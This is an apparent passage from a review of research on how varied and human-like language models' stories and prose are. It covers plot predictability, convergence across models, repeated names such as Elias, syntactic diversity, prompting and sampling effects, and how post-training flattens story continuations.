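A high score means that the model rarely produces the element. Early points get more weight because a plot turn that the model produces after reading only the opening is especially predictable.

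An element's score, −ln *p*, is 0.7 if half the continuations contain it and 3.0 if one in 20 does. The score would be infinite if none did, but the highest scores in the paper are 13.82, which suggests that the researchers replaced zero with one in a million. A story's average score therefore depends mainly on how many of its elements appear in none of the continuations.

Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 50 premises from Reddit and 50 television plot summaries. The models also repeated each other. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while human writers scored more than six points above Llama 3.

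This approach comes closer to measuring plot than counting words does. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.85 with those of four people, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and at most 0.33 for measures of repeated phrases. But the score measures how predictable a story is to a model and does not compare human stories with one another. If a hundred people all finished Kafka's story in the same way, and GPT-4 never did, all their endings would score high.

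### The Artificial Hivemind and its missing baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of variety across models. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

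These figures sound extreme because answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues call this range a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. For a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question.

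The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters on a two-dimensional map of the answers' embeddings, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving, while many other images appeared rarely. These labels correct the description of two main clusters, but they make the models look, if anything, more repetitive.

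Neither study has a human baseline. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so it might also be common in a hundred human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but they suspected that models had written most of what they received.

### Convergence on an average story

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* uses human stories of 200 to 300 words and stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all based on 44 premises from Reddit. Each comparison has a reference story and two candidates, and the task is to pick the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. People judged 100 of the comparisons. Automated methods, which agreed with them about 80% of the time, were used for the rest.

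An automated judge chose which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the judge chose that candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference was written by a human, the judge chose the other human story over a model's only 30.8% of the time. This fell to 6.8% when the comparison was limited to the four strongest models and the judge's most confident judgements.

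The researchers infer that strong models converge on a "mean" narrative, and the geometry supports this inference. If human stories are scattered around a centre in a high-dimensional space, two of them will typically lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre. A model that always wrote the central story would therefore be closer to a given human story than most other human stories are, without closely resembling any of them. However, the filtering of the human stories may exaggerate the effect, because each had at least 100 upvotes and forum readers may well reward an unexpected plot.

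The study also tested two common remedies. In the first, each model saw all the stories its group of models had written so far and was asked to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but machine stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human ones. In the second, the researchers varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for versions of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, from three stages of training. Self-similarity fell from 99% to 77% for the earliest version but barely changed for the two later ones, which had also been trained on preferences or rewards.

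These tests could miss an improvement, because the judge only chooses the closer of two candidates. If asking for something different doubled the distances between machine stories, the judge would make the same choices as long as the human stories were even further away.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) avoided this problem by measuring coverage, the share of human passages that have at least one machine passage within a set distance. They applied the measure to a single genre, Harry Potter fan fiction. As a baseline, a second human sample of the same size covered 88.5% of the first, while five fairly small models covered 46.7% on average.

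The models covered unusual passages least well. In one comparison, fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books were more common in the human passages that a model missed than in the others. Of the machine passages, 97% lay within the range of the human ones, compared with 90% of the second human sample. By this measure, the machine passages covered less of the genre than the human ones but stayed within it more reliably.

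Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage from 39.9% to 53.4%, with only slightly more passages outside the human range, but coverage remained far below the human baseline. Combining passages from several models gave smaller gains with each model added.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Some repetition is easy to see without embeddings. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using five versions of the prompt "Write a story" with no premise. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions and *lighthouse*, which alone appeared in 51.2%. 56% of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

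The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the machine stories as in 2,700 contemporary books, so published fiction does not explain why it appears so often. The name was similarly rare in amateur stories on Reddit.

OLMo 3's training data is public, unlike that of most models, so Hamilton and Mimno searched it for the 11 words. The words were rare in the web text used for the original training. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, but still far rarer than in the model's own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of them.

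The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of stories in the instruction examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. Hamilton and Mimno therefore point to preference data that other developers have probably used too. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which were common in the other stories, and towards harmless subjects such as lighthouse keepers.

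The trace is suggestive but incomplete. Roughly two-thirds of the stories with these words were in the instruction examples, because that set is much larger. Preference data pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the study counted words only in the preferred answers. If Elias is just as common in the rejected answers, the preference data would not have trained the model to favour the name. Retraining OLMo without those 3,053 stories would be a direct test. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) studies post-training differently, by comparing how models continue human stories.

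The prompts also don't specify what the story should be about. A more specific prompt, such as one asking for a story about a bankrupt dentist, will probably not produce a story about a lighthouse, but the dentist may well still be named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures.

### Older and newer models

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* that newer models' news writing varies less than that of older models, even though the newer models are more capable. The study compared opening paragraphs from The New York Times with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The older models, from before October 2023, were early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. The newer ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and a later Mistral.

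The researchers used a hand-built computer grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence and the detailed grammatical class of each word, then calculated the Shannon and Simpson diversity indices for each collection. The human articles hardly changed between 2023 and 2025 and had the most varied constructions. The newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones and a much narrower range of word classes. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up about a third of the human sentences and at most 4% of the newer models'.

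All the older models were base models, while all the newer ones were instruction-tuned and received a longer prompt telling them to write as a professional journalist. The drop in variety could therefore come from the tuning or the prompt rather than from the models being newer. Comparing the base versions of Llama from both periods, with the same prompt, would separate these explanations.

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, found that most of the older models used a wider range of word classes than the journalists did, unlike the result for constructions. Combining all the models' texts did not make the constructions more varied. The Shannon index for the combined set was 3.265, compared with 3.284 for the most varied single model and 3.342 for the journalists. Pooling added a few rare constructions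 but many more instances of the common ones that all the models shared.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, sampled current models repeatedly and found the output of every model *more* diverse than the human reference texts. The benchmark measures surface signs of style, so this result does not contradict the studies of plot, but it shows that whether machine or human writing appears more diverse can depend on the measure and the human texts used.

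Newer models show little sign of giving more varied creative answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 subjects. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had found in earlier models.

### Restoring variety

Better prompts can make answers more varied, but embeddings may exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then pick something else. The embeddings spread out considerably. With these two wordings, the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could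 be chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled.

Selection can also raise variety. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one story piece by piece, sampling 100 versions of each piece and keeping the one with the highest score. The story reached a human-level score but needed about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. When the researchers rescored it with 100 continuations at each point instead of 20, it fell 6.4 points below the human story for the same premise, partly because the selection had favored versions that scored well only on the coarser measure.

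Further training may be more practical. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained small Llama and Gemma models on more fiction, then used reinforcement learning on groups of stories written from the same premise. A story received a higher reward when its group was spread evenly over different genres, styles and tones, and when its names did not appear in the other stories. To qualify for this increase, the story also had to meet a minimum standard for following the prompt and being complete. Diversity measures were on average more than 9% higher than with other methods, and quality was maintained. Embedding distances also increased, although the reward did not include them.

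Part of that gain comes from changing genre, which is little help to someone who wants ten different ghost stories. Rewarding varied plots within one genre would help more directly, but it would require a reliable way to tell when two plots are the same.

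## How genre, prompt, examples and sampling change a model's style

Nieth and colleagues found a dense, noun-heavy style in almost everything seven models wrote, from conversations to news reports. This seems to contradict Rallapalli and colleagues, who compared texts by people and by eleven models and concluded that genre shapes style more than authorship does.

Both can be right. Here are invented averages for nominalisations per 1,000 words in two genres:

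| Writer | Short stories | Academic abstracts | Difference between genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Model A | 18 | 58 | 40 |
| Model B | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Model A uses 8 more nominalisations than people do in each genre, while the genres differ from each other by 40. Its stories are therefore much closer to human stories than to its own abstracts, and a plot of the averages would group the texts by genre. But a researcher who compares model and human texts within one genre will still find more nominalisations in the model's.

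Model B adapts to genre less than people do, but its texts would also group by genre, because its stories are closer to human stories (a distance of 15) than to its own abstracts (a distance of 25). Grouping by genre therefore doesn't show that a model adapts as fully as people do.

Mixing genres can also hide a model's habits. Suppose the standard deviation among texts within each genre is 8. Model A's excess is then one standard deviation, and a cut-off halfway between the human and machine averages would correctly classify 69% of stories as human or machine. When stories and abstracts are mixed, the standard deviation rises to about 22, so the same excess is only 0.4 standard deviations and the best single cut-off correctly classifies about 60% of texts.

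Real data show the same effect. Nieth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Biber features, and it was right 88% of the time on all five of their registers together but 92% to 99% of the time on a single register. *MAGE* (2023), a study of machine-text detection, reports noticeable differences in parts of speech and sentence structure for a single genre or model, but the differences were no longer significant when enough genres and models were combined.

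### Eight genres and eleven older models

Rallapalli and colleagues used texts from *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built to test detectors of machine-generated text. Its human-written part has 13,371 texts in eight genres: abstracts, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews, Wikipedia articles and "books". The "books" are plot summaries of novels, so the dataset has no fiction and poetry is its only literary genre.

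Dugan and colleagues gave the models only a title and a description of the genre. Chat models received requests such as "Write the body of a poem titled", followed by the title. Base models received a line announcing the full text of a poem with that title from a poetry website. The prompts included no instructions about length or style, to imitate everyday use. The researchers generated the texts in November 2023 with models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which are now old. They ran most models under several settings, which produced 34 machine versions of each human text.

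Rallapalli and colleagues averaged each of the 67 Biber features for every combination of eight genres and twelve sources (eleven models plus human writers), which gave 96 sets of averages. They plotted these sets in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The points grouped by genre, with poetry and abstracts towards the edges and news, Wikipedia articles and plot summaries near the centre.

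This supports the claim about genre for these eight, but recipes, poems and abstracts differ in almost every way. Mystery, romance and science fiction are much more alike, and their texts might group by author rather than by genre. Rallapalli and colleagues also write that the models adapted "even without explicit prompting", though every prompt named the genre and many named the website.

For each of the eight genres, they built a tree that grouped sources by similarity, then looked for groups that occurred in at least 40% of the trees. GPT-4 and ChatGPT often appeared together, and human texts often appeared with base models, as the Llama 3 results of Reinhart and colleagues would suggest. At least one chat model, Cohere's, did not group with the other chat models but stayed close to Cohere's other model.

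The models overused nominalisations and relative clauses such as "the dog that bit me". They also overused contractions, which are typical of conversational rather than dense writing. These figures combine all eight genres, so they cannot show whether the contractions come from Reddit posts, where they would be normal, or from abstracts, where they would be odd.

Averages for each genre and source also hide variation. The most useful feature for telling human from machine texts was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Human and machine texts had similar average ratios, but the machine ratios spread beyond the narrow human range. Much of this extra variation probably comes from the method used to choose each word.

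### Sampling and repetition penalties

Dugan and colleagues had each model write once at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, and once at temperature 1. For the open models, they repeated both runs with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared.

The repetition penalty lowers the scores of words that have already occurred, before the program turns those scores into probabilities. Suppose *ship* has a score of 6, *boat* has a score of 5.5, and no other word is possible. At temperature 1, *ship* has a probability of 62%. If *ship* has already occurred, a penalty of 1.2 divides its score by 1.2, which lowers the score to 5 and the probability to 38%. The same penalty applies to common words such as *the* and *and*.

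Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, measured type-token ratios in the same collection. The average for human texts was 0.64.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| MPT-30B, base | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
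| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Not tested |

At temperature 0, the base models kept repeating the same phrases, and GPT-2's average sentence grew to 80 words. Sampling at temperature 1 brought them close to the human ratio. The chat models and GPT-4 hardly changed between the two temperatures. With the repetition penalty, the base version of MPT-30B almost never used a word twice in texts of about 250 words, which is nearly impossible in ordinary English.

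The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because common words recur more often as a text gets longer. Mistral's chat model wrote about 210 words per text at temperature 1, compared with 300 for people, and the shorter length raises its ratio. But length can't explain GPT-2's fall from 0.58 to 0.10, because its texts averaged 365 and 315 words at the two temperatures.

Rallapalli and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model usually affected the Biber features more than the sampling settings did. On their maps, texts by the same model stayed together, except for those by GPT-2, MPT and Mistral. Milička and colleagues' findings on temperature agree with this, so temperature is unlikely to explain a noun-heavy style in current chat assistants. The repetition penalty deserves more attention, especially in verse. A villanelle repeats two whole lines several times, so a strong penalty could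 make a model break the form even if it had learned the rules.

### Five registers described in words

Nieth and colleagues gave their models much more than a title. They built each prompt from the metadata that came with the human text.

| Register | Human texts | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of recorded speech | Speakers' age, gender, dialect and occupation; their relationship, location and topics |
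| Academic writing | Introductions to conference papers | Title and abstract |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline |
| Creative writing | Stories from a Reddit forum | Another user's premise |
| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary |

The seven models were Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each wrote 600 texts per register at temperature 1.

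Nieth and colleagues compared these with 600 human texts by the maximum mean discrepancy. For its similarity score *S*, they standardised the 67 Biber features, so that each text became a list of 67 numbers, and used a radial basis function, usually written as

*S*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between two texts' lists, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Nieth and colleagues set σ to the median distance between human texts in the register. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1, and two lists at the median distance have a similarity of 0.61.

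The squared discrepancy adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It can detect differences between groups even when their means are equal. For example, on a single feature, one human text might be one standard deviation below the average and another one standard deviation above it, while two machine texts are both exactly average. With σ set at 1, the average similarity is 0.568 among the human texts (counting each text's similarity to itself), 1 among the machine texts, and 0.607 between the two groups. The squared discrepancy is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35.

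For samples of 600 human texts, the upper limit of the human-human baseline was about 0.0025 in every register. It isn't zero, partly because each text counts as perfectly similar to itself. For two samples of *n* texts from the same population, this alone adds

2 × (1 − average similarity) ÷ *n*

If different texts have an average similarity of 0.6, that comes to 0.016 for 50 texts and 0.0013 for 600. This helps explain why the baseline fell steeply between 50 and 400 texts and only slowly after that. A distance measured on 50 texts should therefore be compared with a baseline for the same number of texts.

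Every model was outside the baseline in every register, but the order of the models, from closest to human writing to furthest, changed with the register. A Qwen model came closest in conversation, creative writing and news, and Apertus came closest in academic writing and instructions. The Qwen models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters, often came closer than models with 70 billion, so size didn't decide the order. An overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a model to write fiction.

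Relative to the baseline, the models did much worse in conversation than in instructions. This comparison is less reliable than the rankings. Nieth and colleagues standardised the features and set σ separately for each register, so a distance of 0.1 in conversation is not the same amount of difference as 0.1 in news.

The conversation prompt may also have made that register harder to match than necessary. It was for "a conversation between 2 or more people" and included detailed descriptions of the speakers, but not the fact that the human texts were transcripts of recorded speech. Tidy dialogue like that of a play, without the false starts and half-finished sentences of real talk, would have been a reasonable response.

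### Examples of human writing

Users often paste a sample of the style they want into the prompt. Nieth and colleagues tested prompts with one, two or three human texts from the same register. The examples usually made little difference, and even with three, no model reached the human-human baseline.

The smallest Llama model was an exception. Without examples, its stories and news reports were relatively far from the human texts, and examples brought them much closer. But in conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three. A model that already writes passable news probably gains less from seeing a news report, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

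Imitating one person is harder than imitating a register. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models imitate ordinary writers, using 400 writers of news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs. The researchers gave a model five texts by one writer and a summary of another, then asked for a new text in that writer's style. They trained classifiers on the writers' real texts and checked whether the classifiers ranked the right writer among the five most likely. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

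| Kind of writing | No examples | Five examples | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in news and email but struggle in forums and blogs. The results without examples undermine this conclusion for news. Gemini had seen nothing by the journalist, yet the classifier still attributed its text to the right journalist 88% of the time, most likely because journalists cover different topics and the summary revealed the topic. Examples added only 4.5 percentage points in news, compared with 31 in emails and 25 in blogs. Even with examples, Gemini's blog posts remained far from the bloggers' real writing.

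In follow-up tests with three models, increasing the number of examples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse; for emails, it fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such examples show less of the writer's range.

Choosing examples of similar length raised the share of Reddit posts that the detector GPTZero classified as human from 11% to 52%, but fewer of the posts matched the right author on a separate measure of word and grammar habits. The detector and the style measure evidently respond to different features of the text.

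These studies tested examples in a prompt, which leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on an author's books changed style far more in an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon.

### Rewording a prompt and changing the task

Studies based on a single prompt would be of little use if a small change of wording could reverse their results. Nieth and colleagues wrote four more versions of their conversation prompt, changing the order, tone or phrasing of the instructions. One version said "Generate a conversation using the following information" instead of "Please write a conversation given the following context". The order of the seven models stayed the same, and the correlations between their distances under any two versions were at least 0.985.

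Rewording the prompt changed the models' distances from the human texts, more so for the smaller models, despite the high correlation. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if a new wording doubled every distance. The researchers tested rewording only for conversation, so the result doesn't guarantee a stable ranking for stories. A small change could reorder the models where they are closer together.

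*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports similar stability in a different task, where GPT-3.5 rewrote human texts. Prompts for clarity, fluency, formality or an academic style all made the texts more alike in linguistic complexity. These were all requests to polish the text, so a request to keep the author's odd habits might have had a different effect.

Dentella and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed more than the wording. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for essays and encyclopedia entries in two ways:

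- "Write a college argumentative essay" or "Write a Wikipedia article" on a topic, with no length given
- "Pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay" or "Write a 1,000-word encyclopedia page" on the topic

They counted 27 common function words and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. Human-written essays and encyclopedia entries differed clearly. ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main pattern when the prompts were longer. With the shorter prompts, they differed clearly, though less than the human texts did. ChatGPT therefore reduced the differences between genres, like Model B in the invented table, and the size of the reduction depended on the prompt.

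The cause is uncertain because the prompts differed in several ways. The longer prompts specified a length, replaced "Wikipedia" with "encyclopedia" and asked the model to play a student. The average length of ChatGPT's essays rose from 620 words to 824. Changing one element at a time, with several texts for each topic, would show which element mattered.

The long system prompt that Milička and colleagues tested also did more than reword a request. It gave GPT-3.5 the role of ChatGPT, and the researchers had to move the instruction about continuing the text to the end of the prompt. Park and colleagues' five instructions for Korean poems went further, since they named the features to change. Across these studies, a prompt changes style more when it changes the role, length or task than when it only rewords the request. Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that model and genre matter more than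 prompting, but they did not vary the prompts themselves. They compared their results with those of Reinhart and colleagues, who used a different prompt and mostly different models.

In *Tracing Linguistic Footprints of ChatGPT Across Tasks, Domains and Personas*, Shaitarova, Bauer and colleagues (2024) directly tested how the task affects style by giving one model several tasks. They asked ChatGPT to complete, explain and create journalistic, scientific and clinical texts in English and German, and gave it personas suited to each collection of texts.

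Dentella and colleagues warn of "stimulus-hacking", in which researchers try prompts until one produces the result they want. Suppose a model's sonnets don't differ from human ones, and each prompt has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference by accident. A researcher who tries ten prompts, with independent results, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one such difference. Reporting the results for every prompt, as Walsh and colleagues did for their three poetry templates, lets readers see how typical a result is.

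### What continuation and prompted designs estimate

Suppose someone writes a story about a woman who inherits a shop that opens only at night, and tells it entirely through receipts and window notices. In a continuation design, the model is given several of the receipts before it starts writing. If it switches to ordinary narration after a page, it has failed to maintain a style it was shown.

In a prompted design, the model receives only the premise that a woman inherits a shop. If it writes ordinary narration, it does what most human writers would do. Comparing its story with the human story told in receipts would penalize it for not using a form that the prompt never mentioned. For style, a prompted design is therefore fairer when researchers compare whole sets of texts, as Nieth and colleagues do. Researchers can then check whether stories in unusual forms are as common in the machine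 set as in the human one.

A continuation design estimates how well a model maintains a style it has been given. The result depends on the length of the human text and how consistent its author is. A prompted design estimates both which style a model infers from a description and whether it can write in that style, so a poor result could reflect a failure at either. For example, a model that can imitate everyday speech might still respond to a request for "conversation" with a scene from a play.

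Testing one model both on continuing a text and on writing one on request would help separate the styles it can produce from those it produces by default. For example, a model may continue transcripts convincingly but write stage dialogue when asked for a conversation. Heuser's results for rhyme suggest a similar gap, since the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 rhymed much less often when it continued a postwar poem than when it was simply asked for a poem.

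Wang and colleagues came close to a direct comparison for prose. In addition to the five examples and the summary, they gave three models the opening of the real text, up to 50 words or 20% of it, and scored only what the models added. GPTZero then classified more of the texts as human:

| Kind of writing | Without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Emails | 36.8% | 46.5% |
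| Reddit posts | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| Blogs | 9.0% | 21.7% |

The openings didn't consistently make the texts more like the right author's. Attribution to that author rose slightly for Reddit posts but fell from 69% to 61% for emails. In Wang and colleagues' results, examples of matching length increased human-likeness more than the openings did for Reddit posts and blogs, although they say the openings gave the strongest boost across all four kinds of writing. The openings were 50 words long, far shorter than the 500 or so words that Reinhart and colleagues and Milička and colleagues supplied. A researcher could give the same models openings of 0, 50 and 500 words to measure how quickly their usual style fades as the opening gets longer.

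Models overuse nominalisations in both designs, even in the RAID texts, where the model has only a title to work from.

### What a fair prompt tells the model

A human writer usually knows who will read a text, how long it should be and what it is for. A model that lacks this information has to guess, and a wrong guess can look like a fault of style. "Write a horror story" could mean a bedtime story for children or a chapter of a novel. A fairer prompt for a comparison with forum fiction might be:

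> Write a complete horror story of about 1,000 words for an online forum where adults share short fiction for fun. Readers will see the premise above your story. Premise: a woman inherits a shop that opens only at night.

The audience affects vocabulary and how much the writer explains. Dugan and colleagues partly indicated the audience by naming the BBC or IMDb, the film website, in their prompts. Nieth and colleagues mentioned a creative writing forum but didn't say what its readers liked.

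Text length affects both the writing and the measurements. With no target length, GPT-3 averaged fewer than 140 words per text in the RAID collection, while people averaged about 300. A short answer leaves less room for dialogue or description, and it can change measures such as the type-token ratio even if the style is the same. Milička and colleagues asked for at least 5,000 words, which could encourage a model to pace a scene more slowly than an author who is near the end of a text. Nieth and colleagues largely avoided both problems by asking for story openings and cutting all the texts to the same length.

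The purpose of a text can matter as much as its subject. For example, a student's essay has to persuade an examiner, while an encyclopedia entry has to inform a stranger. If the human texts are transcripts, the prompt should include that too, because a transcript and a script serve different purposes.

A researcher who tells a model to use few nominalisations and then counts them is testing whether the model follows instructions. A reasonable rule is to give the model what the human writer knew before starting, plus the length needed for a fair comparison, and to leave out any description of the finished style. Researchers can apply this rule only if they know how the human texts came to be written, which is easy to establish for stories by paid volunteers with written instructions but much harder for poems from an anthology.

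## Which human texts stand for a genre

How the human texts came to be written matters both for choosing them and for writing the prompt. A collection's period, editing, prestige, length and purpose all affect the features that researchers count, so any of them can create an apparent difference between people and machines or hide a real one.

The period of the human poems had a large effect on comparisons of rhyme, where chat models were far from postwar poets but close to those of earlier centuries. Prestigious stories have usually been edited, so they include an editor's work as well as the author's, while a model's story is normally a first draft. Longer human stories may seem to have richer plots, a problem that StoryScope's length check only partly solved. A writer who answers a prompt has to include what it asks for, while one who chooses the subject can leave more unexplained.

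### Three collections and four versions of a model

*Narrative Flattening* shows how much the choice matters, because the same models continued stories from three human collections:

- 3,023 stories of under 5,000 words that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, by 28 recruited writers who answered prompts in workshops, revised their drafts after feedback and needed a workshop leader's approval
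- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction without prior review

The workshop stories average about 1,470 words, compared with 2,760 for *The New Yorker* and 2,610 for StoryStar. Because the collections differ in period, editing, length and task, the study can't show which of these causes a given difference between them.

The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each model wrote five endings from each point, and the researchers compared them with the author's own ending. The models were four successive versions of OLMo 32B: the base model, then versions trained on example answers, then on preferences, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

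### Measuring movement, emotion and style

For thematic movement, the researchers computed an embedding for each sentence and measured the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. The unevenness of a text is

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the jumps divided by their average. Jumps of 1.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.4 have a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of 1.2, so their unevenness is 0.17. Four jumps of 1.2 have an unevenness of zero. A story that stays on one subject and then cuts abruptly to another scores high. In one human ending, friends are singing in a pub, and then it is suddenly election day. In the ending by the final version of OLMo, the friends stay in the pub and make plans. The human ending scored 0.25 and OLMo's scored 0.14.

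A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. The main measure is the share of "charged" sentences, which express conflict (such as anger or disgust), surprise or curiosity. The classifier was trained on labels from GPT-5.5, and on new sentences it chose the same broad group of emotions as GPT-5.5 only 66% of the time.

To compare style, the researchers used embeddings designed to ignore content. They measured the distance between human and machine sentences with the squared maximum mean discrepancy. They also measured how much style varied from story to story.

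### What changed at each stage

| Author of the ending | Unevenness: *New Yorker* | Workshop | StoryStar | Charged sentences: *New Yorker* | Workshop | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 41.0% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 79.2% | 44.9% | 33.4% |
| After example answers | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 36.6% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
| After preferences | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 18.4% |
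| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 20.7% | 19.5% | 17.3% |

The final model's endings moved more evenly than the human ones and had fewer charged sentences in all three collections. The researchers write that each stage narrowed the writing further, but nearly all the change happened by the end of preference training.

The gap in emotion was about 20 percentage points for *The New Yorker*, compared with 7 for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar. The gap in unevenness, however, was at least as large for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*. The claim that professional fiction loses most therefore holds for emotion and style but not for thematic movement.

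The endings also became more alike across collections. The share of charged sentences differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the human collections, and by up to 3.3 between the final model's endings for them. The range in unevenness fell by 62%. The largest style distance between two collections fell from 0.61 to 0.01, even though the model received at least 40% of each story and instructions to keep the story's style.

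The style distances between the machine endings and the human ones moved in opposite directions:

| Version of OLMo | *New Yorker* | Workshop | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.024 |
| After example answers | 0.406 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| After preferences | 0.532 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.516 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Post-training moved the model further from *New Yorker* fiction but closer to the workshop stories. The researchers rescaled the measure for each comparison, so small differences mean little. But rescaling is unlikely to explain opposite trends of this size.

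The Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 model families also had fewer charged sentences after tuning, but only OLMo ended up well below the human authors. The tuned versions of the other three were close to the human level for *The New Yorker* and above it for the other two collections. For StoryStar, 56% of the sentences in Llama's endings were charged, compared with 23% in the human endings.

### The change of prompt format

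The base model received only the opening of the story. The three tuned versions received it in a chat format, with instructions to continue the story in the same style to about a given length. The base model and the first tuned version therefore differ in prompt as well as training.

To separate the effect of the prompt from that of tuning, the researchers gave the base model the same instructions in plain text. For *The New Yorker*, this lowered its share of charged sentences from 79% to 69% and raised its unevenness slightly, from 0.093 to 0.100. Stylistic variation from story to story changed much more, falling from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times, compared with 0.5 times for the first tuned version. Most of the apparent loss of stylistic variety between the base model and the first tuned version could therefore come from the prompt. The instructions had little effect in the other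 two collections. The later versions all used the same prompt format, so comparisons between them don't have this problem.

The base model's *New Yorker* endings averaged 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the human ones averaged 56 sentences of about 16. A very long sentence is more likely to include something emotional, which may help explain the 79%. The model also ran at a temperature of 1.2, and temperature tends to affect base models more than tuned ones.

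### One set of stories, close or far

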